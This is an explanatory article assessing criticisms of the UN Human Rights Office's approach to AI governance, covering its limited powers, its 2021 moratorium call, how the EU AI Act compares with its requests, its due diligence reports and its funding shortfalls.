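# Criticisms and limits of the UN Human Rights Office's approach to AI governance

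## What the Office asks for on AI and what powers it has

The Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR, or the Office) is the branch of the UN secretariat that works on human rights, with headquarters in Geneva. Michelle Bachelet led it as High Commissioner from 2018 to 2022, and Volker Türk has led it since. The Office bases its approach to artificial intelligence on human rights law that governments have already accepted, rather than on new ethical principles. On that basis, it called in 2021 for a moratorium on some AI systems until safeguards are in place. In 2025 and 2026 it published reports on how companies and states should check AI for harm to people's rights. In September 2026 Türk warned of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

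Critics say that governments have largely ignored the Office's calls on AI, that the Office has too little money and cannot compel anyone to act, and that its method is better suited to addressing discrimination and surveillance than catastrophic risks. Whether these criticisms are fair depends partly on what the UN's members set the Office up to do.

### One office among several bodies

UN Library Geneva traces discussion of a High Commissioner to a 1951 proposal by Uruguay. The General Assembly created the post only on 20 December 1993, when it adopted resolution 48/141 without a vote. The resolution, *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), gives the holder "principal responsibility" for the UN's human rights work. It also places the holder under the authority of the Secretary-General and requires the holder to respect the sovereignty and domestic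 jurisdiction of states.

Journalists and campaigners often credit the Office with statements that other UN bodies made. The confusion is understandable, since even a specialist guide, Digital Watch's *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, covers four sets of actors in one entry. The Human Rights Council consists of 47 elected member states, which adopt resolutions and request reports from the Office. The treaty bodies are ten committees of independent experts, each of which monitors how states carry out a core human rights treaty. The special procedures are individual experts and working groups whom the Council appoints to study a theme or a country. The Office supplies the secretariat for the Council and the treaty bodies but does not write their conclusions.

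*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) was written by the independent experts of the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, not by the Office, although it looks like an Office report and went to the same Council. Its footnotes list the Office's own 2025 report separately. In a 2024 mapping report on the UN's human rights work on digital technology, the Office counted at least 135 reports by special procedures alone that discuss some aspect of digitalisation. The World Federation of United Nations Associations reprints the mapping report in its *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025).

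### From treaty to welfare office

The Office starts from the claim that existing law already covers AI. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (OHCHR, 2021) applies this claim to privacy, which article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. A state may interfere with privacy only on the basis of a law, for a legitimate purpose, and by necessary and proportionate means. It must choose the least intrusive option that works, and it may not discriminate. This test does not depend on the technology, so the Office applies it to a face recognition camera much as a court would apply it to a phone tap. The Office wants a ban on uses that fail the test outright, such as social scoring of individuals by governments.

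States have the main obligations. The Office's June 2026 report, which CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* summarises, uses the traditional division into duties to respect, protect and fulfil. States must respect rights by not violating them, protect them by stopping others, including companies, from violating them, and fulfil them by taking positive steps so that people can enjoy them in practice.

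Human rights treaties bind states, not companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, are meant to address this. They have three pillars: the state's duty to protect people from abuse by companies, the company's responsibility to respect human rights, and access to remedy for victims. The word "responsibility" is deliberate, since the Principles are not a treaty and disregarding them does not in itself break international law. Human Rights Council resolution 53/29, adopted in 2023, called states "the primary duty-bearers" and only encouraged states and companies to put the Principles into practice.

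The Office wants both states and companies to carry out human rights due diligence throughout the life of an AI system. This is a continuing process in which an organisation identifies the harm to people's rights that it causes, contributes to or is directly linked to, prevents or reduces that harm, and accounts for what it did. If the process shows no way to make a particular use of AI compatible with human rights, the Office says that use should end.

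Before a welfare agency buys a system that flags claimants for possible fraud, it has to find a legal basis for pooling the data and ask whether a less invasive check would catch the same fraud. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, so the argument will be about necessity and proportionality, where the error rate matters a lot. Suppose that 1% of 500,000 claimants cheat, and that the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It will flag 4,500 cheats and 9,900 honest people. The vendor could truthfully advertise a 2% false alarm rate, even though more than two-thirds of the people flagged would be honest.

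The agency should therefore demand evidence on accuracy and bias, consult claimants, publish its impact assessment and refuse any contract that would prevent an audit. The vendor is responsible for testing for discriminatory results even if the agency doesn't ask it to. Once the system is running, the agency should tell claimants that software played a part in the decision, and an official should review each flag before anyone loses money. The agency should keep checking whether errors fall more heavily on some groups, since a system that passed its first assessment may do worse when the population or the data changes. Claimants who are wrongly flagged need a way to challenge the decision and recover any lost benefits. A vendor that contributed to the harm should help repair it.

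In 2021, OHCHR described a fraud detection system that the Dutch authorities had used to target low-income and minority neighbourhoods. It combined records on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance. A Dutch court banned the system for infringing the right to privacy. The Office agreed with the result but had no power to impose it.

### What the Office can do about it

Resolution 48/141 lists eleven responsibilities for the High Commissioner. These include duties to promote and protect all rights, make recommendations to UN bodies, coordinate, "engage in a dialogue with all Governments", and provide technical help to states that request it. The broadest responsibility is to play an active role in preventing violations from continuing throughout the world, but the UN General Assembly gave the High Commissioner no means of enforcing it.

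In practice the Office does five things about AI:

- It writes reports, usually because the Council has requested them.
- It advises. Its B-Tech project gives technology companies guidance on the Guiding Principles, and in November 2025 Türk announced a helpdesk on business and human rights, according to Global Issues' *UN rights chief* (2025).
- It comments on draft laws. During the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, for instance, it sent an open letter.
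- It brings people together. At a Geneva meeting of 180 practitioners, policymakers and advocates, which Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) records, B-Tech helped to launch a project on building due diligence into the design of AI products.
- It speaks in public, which is how most people come across it.

The Office cannot inspect a company's models, fine anyone, judge a complaint or order a ministry to switch off a system. In some countries, a claimant who has lost in the national courts can complain to the Human Rights Committee, one of the treaty bodies, but not to the Office.

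Unlike the European Commission, the Office has no statute to enforce, though its mandate is worldwide and the Commission's statute covers only one market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...".

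### Standards without sanctions

An obvious objection is that a standard without a sanction changes little, because a government can endorse it without giving anything up. The Council's July 2024 debate on the mapping report gives this some support. The Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights and New and Emerging Technologies* (2024) reports that 53 country delegations spoke, and all of them agreed that new technologies could drive sustainable development if they served the greater public good, which commits none of them to any action. Many also supported governance based on human rights, which is more specific but still leaves each government to decide what it will change at home.

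In the report that WFUNA reprints, the Office argued that any gaps in protection come from poor implementation, since the obligations already exist. If so, the Office cannot supply what is missing. It also named the scattering of UN documents across several poorly searchable databases as a major obstacle. Better search tools would help an official who is drafting a law, but they seem unlikely to move a government that has read the recommendation and wants to keep its cameras.

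There are two better replies. One is that member states chose these limits. They wrote respect for sovereignty into the mandate, and they very probably would not have agreed without a vote, or at all, to create a High Commissioner with power to fine or inspect. The other is that UN standards were meant to work indirectly. They take effect when legislators copy them into national law and judges use them to interpret rights that are already binding. In 2025, Global Issues reported Türk's version of this argument, which is that legal obligations increasingly back the demand that businesses respect human rights.

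Evidence for the court route is weaker than the Office's confidence in it suggests. The mapping report's footnoted example of a court citing UN human rights reports, *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), concerns encrypted messages. At least one documented case, *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) at the European Court of Human Rights, does concern AI. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found pictures of the protest on the messaging service Telegram, identified Glukhin and arrested him a week later. Glukhin said officers credited the face recognition cameras in the underground. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283. The European Court found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression.

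The judgment in *Glukhin v Russia* reproduces five paragraphs and two recommendations from the Office's June 2020 report on technology and protest. The Office's work also reached the judges through the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, whose *Glukhin v Russia Third Party Intervention* (2022) cited the Office's 2018 privacy report.

The long quotation from the Office sits in a survey of international material, beside European guidelines and an EU directive that point in a similar direction. It shows that the judges had the Office's view in front of them, but not that it changed the result. They also did not go as far as the Office, which had recommended that states never use face recognition to identify peaceful protesters. As Cocito (2024) explained in *Glukhin v. Russia*, the court called the technology highly intrusive but left room for it under detailed rules and strong safeguards. Russia,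 which lost the case, had already stopped communicating with the court in March 2022, and Biometric Update's *ECJ hits Russia with human rights violations due to facial recognition use* gives 16 September 2022 as the date when its obligations under the European Convention ended. Any practical effect will therefore come in the countries that still belong to the Convention. Court rulings are a possible route for the Office's standards, but a slow one, and the standards can become less strict along the way.

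### Who the criticisms are aimed at

Some criticisms apply to the Office itself. Its guidance can be hard to find or too general to use, and UN bodies sometimes duplicate or contradict one another where the Office might have coordinated them better. Governments and companies have also lacked a settled way to request detailed advice from it. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024), in *AI Global Governance*, noted that the digital advisory mechanism proposed by the Secretary-General, which the Office would facilitate, did not yet exist. Several of these complaints come from the Office's own survey. Better management would resolve some of them, but others would require more staff.

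Other criticisms apply to the member states, which wrote the mandate, approve the regular budget and decide whether to legislate. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights objected that negotiators had exempted law enforcement and migration authorities from the AI Act's duty to disclose high-risk systems in a public database. It also found that public buyers have little time to question what AI vendors tell them. Sanchez-Graells, in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, concluded that governments without enough capacity of their own cannot regulate AI through purchasing. For example, even excellent guidance from the Office will not protect claimants at the welfare agency described above if nobody on its staff can see what is wrong with the vendor's 2% figure.

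Other objections concern human rights law itself. Its treaties bind states, but private companies build the most capable AI. Its remedies work best for an identifiable person who can show a particular harm, and its proportionality test is easier to apply to a known intrusion than to an unprecedented disaster of uncertain probability. Much of the published criticism is of this kind. It does not name the Office and would apply equally to the European Court of Human Rights. Türk has at least implicitly accepted part of this criticism by supporting negotiations on a binding treaty on business and human rights.

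These objections apply to the Office in one respect, because it has made a broad claim for the law it relies on. In 2021 OHCHR wrote that "only a comprehensive human rights-based approach can ensure sustainable solutions" to the problems of AI. Showing that due diligence cannot cope with a catastrophic risk would be evidence against that claim, but would not by itself show that the Office does its job badly.

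## The 2021 call for a moratorium and what governments did

### What Bachelet asked for

On 15 September 2021 Michelle Bachelet presented the Office's report on AI and privacy, which has the UN document number A/HRC/48/31. In its recommendations, OHCHR asked states to do three things:

- ban AI applications that "cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law";
- place a moratorium on selling or using any AI system that poses a high risk to human rights, until adequate safeguards exist;
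- impose a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, which means identifying people at a distance by face, gait or other bodily features.

Unlike a ban, a moratorium ends once the authorities meet its conditions. For remote biometric recognition, they must show that they comply with privacy and data protection standards and that the technology has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. They must also meet five conditions the Office set in June 2020, when it called for a moratorium on facial recognition at peaceful protests: human rights due diligence before and during use, independent oversight, strict privacy law, openness about the systems and their suppliers, and due diligence by the companies involved. In a 2022 report, the Office also called for moratoriums on the sale and use of hacking tools, including spyware.

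Some news coverage reported the call as a halt to all AI. The opening sentence of UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021) left out the limit to high-risk systems. So did the headline of Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Calls for Moratorium* (2021), although the article included it in the first line. DW's *UN urges moratorium on some AI systems* (2021) kept the limit. The Office's press release, which Scoop reprinted as *Artificial Intelligence Risks To Privacy Demand Urgent Action* (2021), referred to systems that "pose a serious risk to human rights". It would therefore be unfair to count every new AI product since 2021 as a defeat for the Office.

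The Office caused some of the confusion by naming priority sectors, such as policing, welfare, employment and health care, without giving a test for deciding which systems within them were high-risk. A government that wanted to comply with the general moratorium would have had to draw up its own list. The request about biometric recognition is much more specific, so it is the better one for checking what governments did.

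### What counts as uptake

A government could act on the call by adopting the moratorium, banning the same use by law, or citing the Office in a law. Adopting the moratorium would be the best evidence of the Office's influence, because few other bodies made quite the same demand. A similar ban would show that the government agreed with the Office, though it may have had other reasons for the ban, and a citation would show that someone had read the Office's work.

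No national government appears to have adopted either AI moratorium in full. Italy came closest in December 2021, when its parliament suspended facial recognition cameras in public places but exempted law enforcement, the use that most concerned the Office. In its 2020 report, the Office had praised cities that had already banned government use of the technology. In 2022 it noted further local and regional bans, but found that most authorities were still running biometric surveillance without a legal basis.

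Costa Rica was the first country to call for a moratorium on spyware, according to an Access Now article that Amnesty International (2022) cites. Independent UN experts had called for one in August 2021, a year before the Office's 2022 report, so the Office can claim little of the credit.

Citations of the Office's work are easier to find, though most involve no commitment. In October 2021 the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 48/4, which welcomed the Office's work on privacy and noted its reports "with interest", wording that does not endorse any particular recommendation. Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, in *Interactive Dialogue on the report of OHCHR on the right to privacy* (2022), thanked the High Commissioner and agreed that many states abuse hacking tools. The European Union's AI Act does not cite the Office, although its recitals refer to a general comment by the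 UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. The strongest citation is probably still in the *Glukhin* judgment, where the European Court of Human Rights quoted the Office's 2020 report on protests.

### The open letter and the AI Act

The AI Act is the main test of whether lawmakers banned the same uses. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and negotiators from the Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2023. Volker Türk had written to the EU institutions the month before, on 8 November.

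In the annex to *Open letter to European Union highlights issues with AI Act*, Türk (2023) supported bans on individual crime prediction, on AI that infers people's emotions, and on untargeted scraping of images to build face databases. He also wanted a ban on using biometric data to sort people by skin colour, gender or other protected characteristics. The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 to ban live recognition in public spaces without exceptions. Türk welcomed its "strong position" on remote biometric surveillance but did not explicitly call for the same ban.

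Much of the letter was about keeping loopholes out of the Act. The Act's main duties on testing and documentation apply to high-risk systems, and Türk objected to letting companies decide for themselves that their systems were not high-risk. He also opposed a blanket exemption for national security and exceptions for police and border control. He supported wide-ranging impact assessments and pointed out that some leading AI companies were already assessing their effects on human rights.

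The table compares the Office's requests with the Act. The letter does not mention social scoring, so that request comes from the 2021 report.

| Use | What the Office wanted | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | A ban on scoring by governments | Bans scoring by public or private bodies if it leads to unjustified, disproportionate or out-of-context treatment |
| Live facial recognition by police | A moratorium (2021), then support for Parliament's position (2023) | Bans it in public spaces, with three exceptions |
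| Individual crime prediction | A ban | Bans predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Migration and border uses | No special exceptions | Allows many of them as high-risk systems, with less public disclosure |
| Impact assessments | Assessments by public and private users, with published results and a say for affected people | Requires them from public bodies and some private ones, from December 2027 |

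Under the exception for crime prediction, police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime, according to WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024). A system that combines a personality profile with an arrest record might therefore escape the ban, depending on how courts interpret the word "solely" in the ban.

The Office got the ban it wanted on untargeted scraping of face images. The ban it requested on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, so police and border guards may still use such systems. Member states kept the exemption for national security. Companies can still judge some of their own systems not to be high-risk, although they must document their reasons and register the system.

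### The delay of 2026

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but most of the protections the Office wanted for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. In June 2026 the Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Its amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as policing, migration and welfare by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Those rules include the duty to carry out impact assessments.

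The official reason, set out in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025, and published their first harmonised standard under the Act only in October 2026. Türk's letter had identified standards as a weak point, but he was worried about secrecy and a lack of human rights expertise rather than lateness.

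The amendments kept the existing bans and added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Impact assessments became somewhat lighter because a new clause, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessments.

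Some critics disagreed with the Office and wanted lawmakers to loosen the Act further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only postponed the problem. Lawmakers kept every ban despite such pressure, which made the result better for the Office than the delay alone would suggest.

### A police van outside a station

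Suppose police in an EU city want to park a van with live facial recognition cameras outside a railway station to look for a man they suspect of armed robbery. Under the moratorium proposed in 2021, they would have to show that the software is accurate and does not misidentify some groups more than others. They would also need strict privacy rules for face data, an independent overseer and a human rights assessment, and would have to tell the public who supplied the system and how accurate it is. They could not use the van, whoever they were looking for, until all of this was in place.

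The Act also starts from a ban. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives a similar example of what Article 5 covers, in which police cameras scan a shopping mall for wanted people. But the Act makes exceptions for uses strictly necessary for one of three purposes, which INNOQ summarises in its online edition. Police may search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

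The list includes armed robbery but not shoplifting, so the police could use the van to search for armed robbery suspects if national law allows live recognition. They would have to limit where and when they search and whom they search for, assess the effect on people's rights, and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they could start without approval if they requested it within 24 hours.

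The Act is stricter than the Office on prior approval, which the Office in 2020 had only asked states to consider requiring. For now, it is weaker on accuracy and bias. Lawmakers postponed its detailed rules on the accuracy and training data of such systems to December 2027, along with the rest of the high-risk part, but the exceptions have been available since February 2025. Police can therefore start using the cameras before those rules apply, the reverse of the order the Office asked for. EU data protection law already binds the police, so the gap is only partial.

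The Act also does little to restrict the sale of these systems. WilmerHale notes that the ban covers police use of live recognition systems but not placing them on the market, so a European company can still sell them to police forces abroad. In 2022 OHCHR had asked for a moratorium on both domestic and international sales. It also warned that identifying people later from recordings can be just as intrusive as doing it live, but the Act classifies such searches as high-risk rather than banning them.

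Police use of facial recognition has continued to spread. By 2022, according to OHCHR, thousands of law enforcement agencies had used a tool from Clearview AI, which built its database by scraping billions of photographs from the internet. In March 2025 the parliament of Hungary, an EU member, banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. The Office had asked states in 2020 never to identify peaceful protesters in this way. In August 2025 the British government, which the Act does not bind, announced ten more live facial recognition vans for seven police forces.

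### Why governments want the cameras

The Act's exceptions reflect governments' main arguments, which are about serious crime, missing people and terrorism. The Office accepts that these are legitimate aims. In 2022 it wrote that police should use biometric recognition in public only against serious crimes or serious threats to public safety, and only with all the safeguards in place, which is close to what the Act allows. The remaining disagreement about this police use is mostly over which safeguards must come first and whether the cameras do enough good to justify scanning everyone who walks past.

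The Office's evidence on that last point is mixed. It cited studies in which surveillance cameras brought at most modest reductions in some crimes, such as car theft, and generally had no visible effect on violent crime. But those studies concern ordinary cameras, which are meant to deter offenders, so they are of little use in judging how often a van finds a particular suspect or a missing child. A police force could answer the Office better by publishing its results, including its false matches, than either side does with general arguments.

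The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act gives this as a reason for its exemption. Türk warned that exempting security, police and border uses would create a "substantial and extremely concerning gap" in protection. He was right that these agencies use some of the most intrusive tools. The treaties are a reason for an EU law to leave them out, but they don't justify a government's refusal to set equivalent limits at home.

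Campaigners suspected motives other than public safety. In Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), 70 civil society groups and 34 experts alleged that governments and security industry lobbyists were pressing lawmakers to trade away rights. This allegation came from one side during a negotiation and does not show that the public safety arguments were insincere.

### The General Assembly resolutions of 2024

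Outside Europe, the UN General Assembly came closest to taking up the Office's call. In March 2024 it adopted a US-led resolution, 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The resolution calls on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. The first part is almost the same as the ban the Office requested in 2021. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a China-led resolution, 78/311, which is mainly about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

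Both resolutions passed without a vote, so governments with very different surveillance policies accepted the same language. Agreement was easier because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and because resolution 78/265 does not specify which systems fail the test. A government can support it and still maintain that its own cameras comply.

Both resolutions also cover only non-military AI, which includes AI used in ordinary policing. The AI Act similarly excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In 2021 the Office had repeated the Secretary-General's call for a global prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons, which neither resolution addresses.

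### Did the Office change anything?

The AI Act resembles the Office's requests, but the order of events suggests that the Office was not the source of the Act's bans. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, five months before Bachelet's call, and slides published by the Council of the EU show that the proposal already included bans on social scoring by public authorities and on live biometric identification by police. The Office's report welcomed the proposal, and its footnote on social scoring cites a submission from the EU. On these two uses, at least some of the influence seems to have gone from the EU to the Office.

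The list of bans then grew during the negotiations, when outside pressure could have had more effect. But the Parliament voted for bans on crime prediction, emotion recognition and face scraping in June 2023, before Türk wrote his letter. Many others were also pushing for these bans. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal study of the bans, lists the EU's data protection bodies, its Economic and Social Committee, and campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now. In June 2021, the data protection bodies had called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people in public spaces, which went further than the Office's moratorium.

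Campaigners did find the letter useful, since it gave their side of the negotiation a respected source to cite. ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) cites it in calling for a full ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, and the Amnesty letter lists the High Commissioner among the supporters of the Parliament's position. It is unknown whether this changed any government's mind, and finding out would require testimony from the negotiators.

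It is therefore fair to say that governments "largely ignored" the proposed moratoriums, but not the proposed bans. EU lawmakers prohibited several uses that the Office had opposed, though most likely for reasons that did not depend on the Office.

### The case for waiting

The Office's reply is that states should not wait for proof of harm before they act. In 2021 it justified moratoriums by saying that risks can take time to assess and address. Bachelet said that "we cannot afford to continue playing catch-up". The Office still recommended precaution in its June 2026 report. At the launch in 2021, the Office's Tim Engelhardt said he did not expect a solution within a year, UN News reported.

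This is a reasonable argument for a pause, particularly for cameras that can scan thousands of people an hour. It puts the burden of proof on the police, who have the data on errors, rather than on people who may never learn that a camera misidentified them. But during a pause, some searches for missing people will take longer or fail. In 2022 the Office accepted narrow uses, provided safeguards exist first. It set no deadline for those safeguards and cannot compel anyone, so a government that neither builds them nor switches off its cameras faces no penalty from the Office.

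## Human rights due diligence for AI: gaps in enforcement and funding

A moratorium would stop only the riskiest AI systems. For the others, the Office relies on human rights due diligence, the ongoing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm. In 2025 it published a report on what this means for technology companies, and in June 2026 it published another on what it means for states. The Office depends on governments and companies to carry out due diligence, and on governments for most of its money.

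### What the reports ask for

The 2025 report, A/HRC/59/32, covers companies that develop or use AI. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *OHCHR report was presented on the application of guiding principles*, the Office asked states to require due diligence throughout an AI system's life. It asked companies to set up complaint procedures, consult the people affected and be open about risks, and investors to favour companies that respect human rights. It also raised the often exploitative conditions of workers who prepare data for AI, so due diligence has to start well before there is a product to test.

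The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights also published a report in 2025, A/HRC/59/53, for organisations that buy AI rather than build it. It deals mostly with "narrow AI", meaning systems made for specific tasks.

In its June 2026 report, A/HRC/62/33, the Office argued that due diligence is already a legal duty of states. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* traces this argument to two disputes between countries. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that damaged land in the United States. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters. The principle is that a state must act on dangers it knows about or ought to know about. Researchers have documented biased and mistaken AI systems for years, so the Office says governments can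 no longer claim they were unaware of the risks. García Salamanca notes that a government would, in effect, have to show that a system is safe before using it, rather than wait for someone to prove harm.

The Office also wants assessments to cover harm to groups and harm that builds up over time, which a check on one system can miss. Suppose a welfare office, a tax office and a housing office each use software that wrongly flags 2% of honest people a year. If the errors are independent, an honest person who deals with all three has about a 6% chance of a false flag each year, and a 45% chance over ten years. In practice the systems may well use similar data, and would then tend to flag the same people repeatedly. Each office could pass its own assessment without anyone checking the combined risk.

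The Office says an agency should not deploy a system if it cannot reduce the risks enough. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* lists law enforcement, borders, migration, welfare and military uses as the areas where the Office thinks this precaution may be needed. By including military uses, the Office goes further than the EU's AI Act and General Assembly resolutions 78/265 and 78/311, which leave them out.

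### Who checks, and what happens if nobody does

The table shows how the Office's main requests apply to a public agency that uses AI. The last column gives the likely result in a country with no national law to back each request.

| Step | Who must act | Who should check | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment before and during use | The agency | An independent oversight body | The agency may not notice errors or bias |
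| Public procurement | The agency and the vendor | Independent assessors, with audit rights in the contract | The vendor can refuse to explain the system |
| Public register of AI systems | The government | The oversight body, journalists and campaigners | People may not know that the system exists |
| Human review and remedy | The agency, and the vendor if it contributed | Courts or a complaints body | The person harmed bears the loss |
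| Not deploying if risks remain too high | The agency or the legislature | Courts or the oversight body | The system stays in use |

The weakness is that a government has to create and fund most of the bodies that would check it, so an unwilling government can leave the oversight body unfunded or never set it up. A government that wants its agencies to do better can still use the list as a plan.

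The Working Group found that states are largely buying and using AI "without adequate safeguards", which Sanchez-Graells singles out as a key finding. This is an informed judgment based on more than 75 written submissions, as well as interviews and consultations, rather than a count of systems. When the Working Group presented its report in 2025, it said that people harmed by AI still faced opaque complaint procedures and legal barriers, according to Geneva Centre's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025). The Working Group wanted to shift the burden of proof to AI providers, which would help claimants who have no access to the software.

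CADE reports that the Office wants national supervisors in high-risk areas to have powers to investigate companies, enforce the rules and order independent audits. The Office proposed nothing comparable for states that ignore their own duties. García Salamanca points out that its report ends by recommending the Office's advisory services, with no binding way to make a state comply. The Office has no power to create such a mechanism, but it could have suggested one.

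Review by the UN treaty bodies is the nearest thing to an international check. They examine each country only every few years, and the UN's cash crisis has widened this enforcement gap by slowing them further. *UN financial crisis*, a compilation by the Geneva campaign group International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), records that they lost 30% of their meeting time in 2025. By January 2026 they had a backlog of 332 state reports. The Human Rights Committee, which hears individual complaints, cancelled its autumn session for the first time, and its delays in handling complaints grew.

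### Unclear law or unmet expectations?

Lottie Lane, a legal scholar, argues that human rights law is too unclear on AI, especially about what it requires of companies. The Office had seemed to reject this view in 2024, when it attributed gaps in protection to poor implementation rather than missing obligations. But its 2026 report partly supports Lane. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the Office wrote that states' obligations on AI have received comparatively little attention and urgently need clarification.

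These positions are compatible if the obligations exist but nobody has worked out what they require in detail. For example, a duty not to discriminate clearly applies to a welfare algorithm, but it does not specify which error rates the agency should compare or how large a difference is acceptable. The 2026 report helps with states but does less about Lane's main concern, because the Guiding Principles give companies a responsibility rather than a treaty obligation, and more guidance will not change that.

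Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and former chair of the Human Rights Committee, argues that UN expectations of technology companies remain largely unmet. The Working Group similarly reported that many businesses were still at an early stage of understanding how the AI they use affects human rights.

If Lane is right, the Office can do a lot by explaining the law better. If companies understand what the UN wants and still don't do it, somebody has to compel them, and the Office can't. Both problems probably exist, but knowing noncompliance seems more serious for large technology companies, which can afford lawyers to interpret the Principles.

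### B-Tech and the evidence on companies

The Office works with technology companies mainly through its B-Tech project. In a 2022 report, the Office said it had launched the project to get both states and technology companies to apply the Guiding Principles. B-Tech publishes guidance and has a "community of practice" for companies.

Geneva Centre (2024) reports that the Office told the Human Rights Council it had been "increasingly successful" in improving how companies apply the Principles. This is the Office's assessment of its own project. In the 2022 report, the Office also acknowledged that campaigners, technology companies and other stakeholders had described continuing gaps.

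Better evidence would be a case in which a company dropped a product, changed a design or compensated someone because of B-Tech's advice. A comparison with similar companies outside the project would also help, although the companies that join probably already care most about human rights. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to credit B-Tech with making the Principles easier for technology companies to use, but not with reducing harm.

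### Binding rules and the retreat in Europe

The Office recommends what the Guiding Principles call a "smart mix" of binding and voluntary measures. Law sets a minimum that regulators enforce, while guidance and incentives help companies with problems that a statute cannot describe in advance. This makes sense for AI, since a detailed rule about today's systems may not fit next year's. But the approach depends on the binding measures, because a company can ignore guidance with few consequences if no regulator backs it.

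Governments often prefer to keep due diligence voluntary. In the 2025 *UK Statement with the Working Group on Transnational Corporations*, British diplomats said they "expect all businesses" to carry out due diligence in line with the Guiding Principles, but this expectation carries no penalty for businesses that fail to do so.

Türk also supports a treaty on business and human rights, which states have been negotiating since 2014. Global Issues' *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge* (2025) reports that he reaffirmed his support in November 2025, citing courts in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia that had found companies could be held accountable for human rights abuses. Those rulings concerned companies' operations, supply chains and environmental practices, so they only indirectly support liability over AI. A treaty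 would oblige only the states that join it to regulate companies, so it would do little about AI developers if the countries where they are based stayed out.

Business groups have objected to mandatory due diligence mainly because of its cost and the risk that it will put companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. They have had some success in weakening the EU's 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires large companies to look for and address human rights and environmental harm in their operations and supply chains. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to raise the directive's thresholds from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. They also dropped an EU-wide rule on companies' liability to victims, leaving the matter to national law, and postponed compliance until July 2029.

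The cost objection is strongest for smaller firms, which may have to answer long questionnaires from every large customer, and weaker for the biggest technology companies, whose products reach millions of people. Voluntary due diligence also hurts competitiveness, since a careful company pays for checks that its rivals can skip. A binding rule removes that disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not against companies elsewhere.

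In June 2026 the Office still cited the directive as an emerging model, together with the AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. By then EU lawmakers had cut back the directive, and in the same month the European Parliament voted to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Office can reasonably say that these were not its decisions, but its case for a "smart mix" of voluntary and binding measures assumes that governments will adopt binding rules, and in Europe they have recently been weakening and delaying them.

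### The Office's money

The Office gets most of its money from the UN regular budget, which member states must fund, and from voluntary contributions. The figures below cover the whole Office, and most of its work has nothing to do with AI.

| Year | Regular budget approved | Regular budget received | Voluntary money sought | Voluntary money received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $246 million | $191.5 million | $500 million | $262 million |
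| 2026 | $224.3 million | $42.4 million by early February | $400 million | About $212 million (June projection) |

In 2025 the Office therefore received about 61% of what it had been promised or had asked for. This figure somewhat overstates the shortfall, because the appeal to donors is partly aspirational. In UN Transcripts' *Launch of the UN Human Rights Report 2025* (2026), Türk said of the $400 million sought for 2026 that "we know that we are not going to get it". He aimed instead to match the previous year's $262 million. The gap in the regular budget is more serious, since the General Assembly had approved that money.

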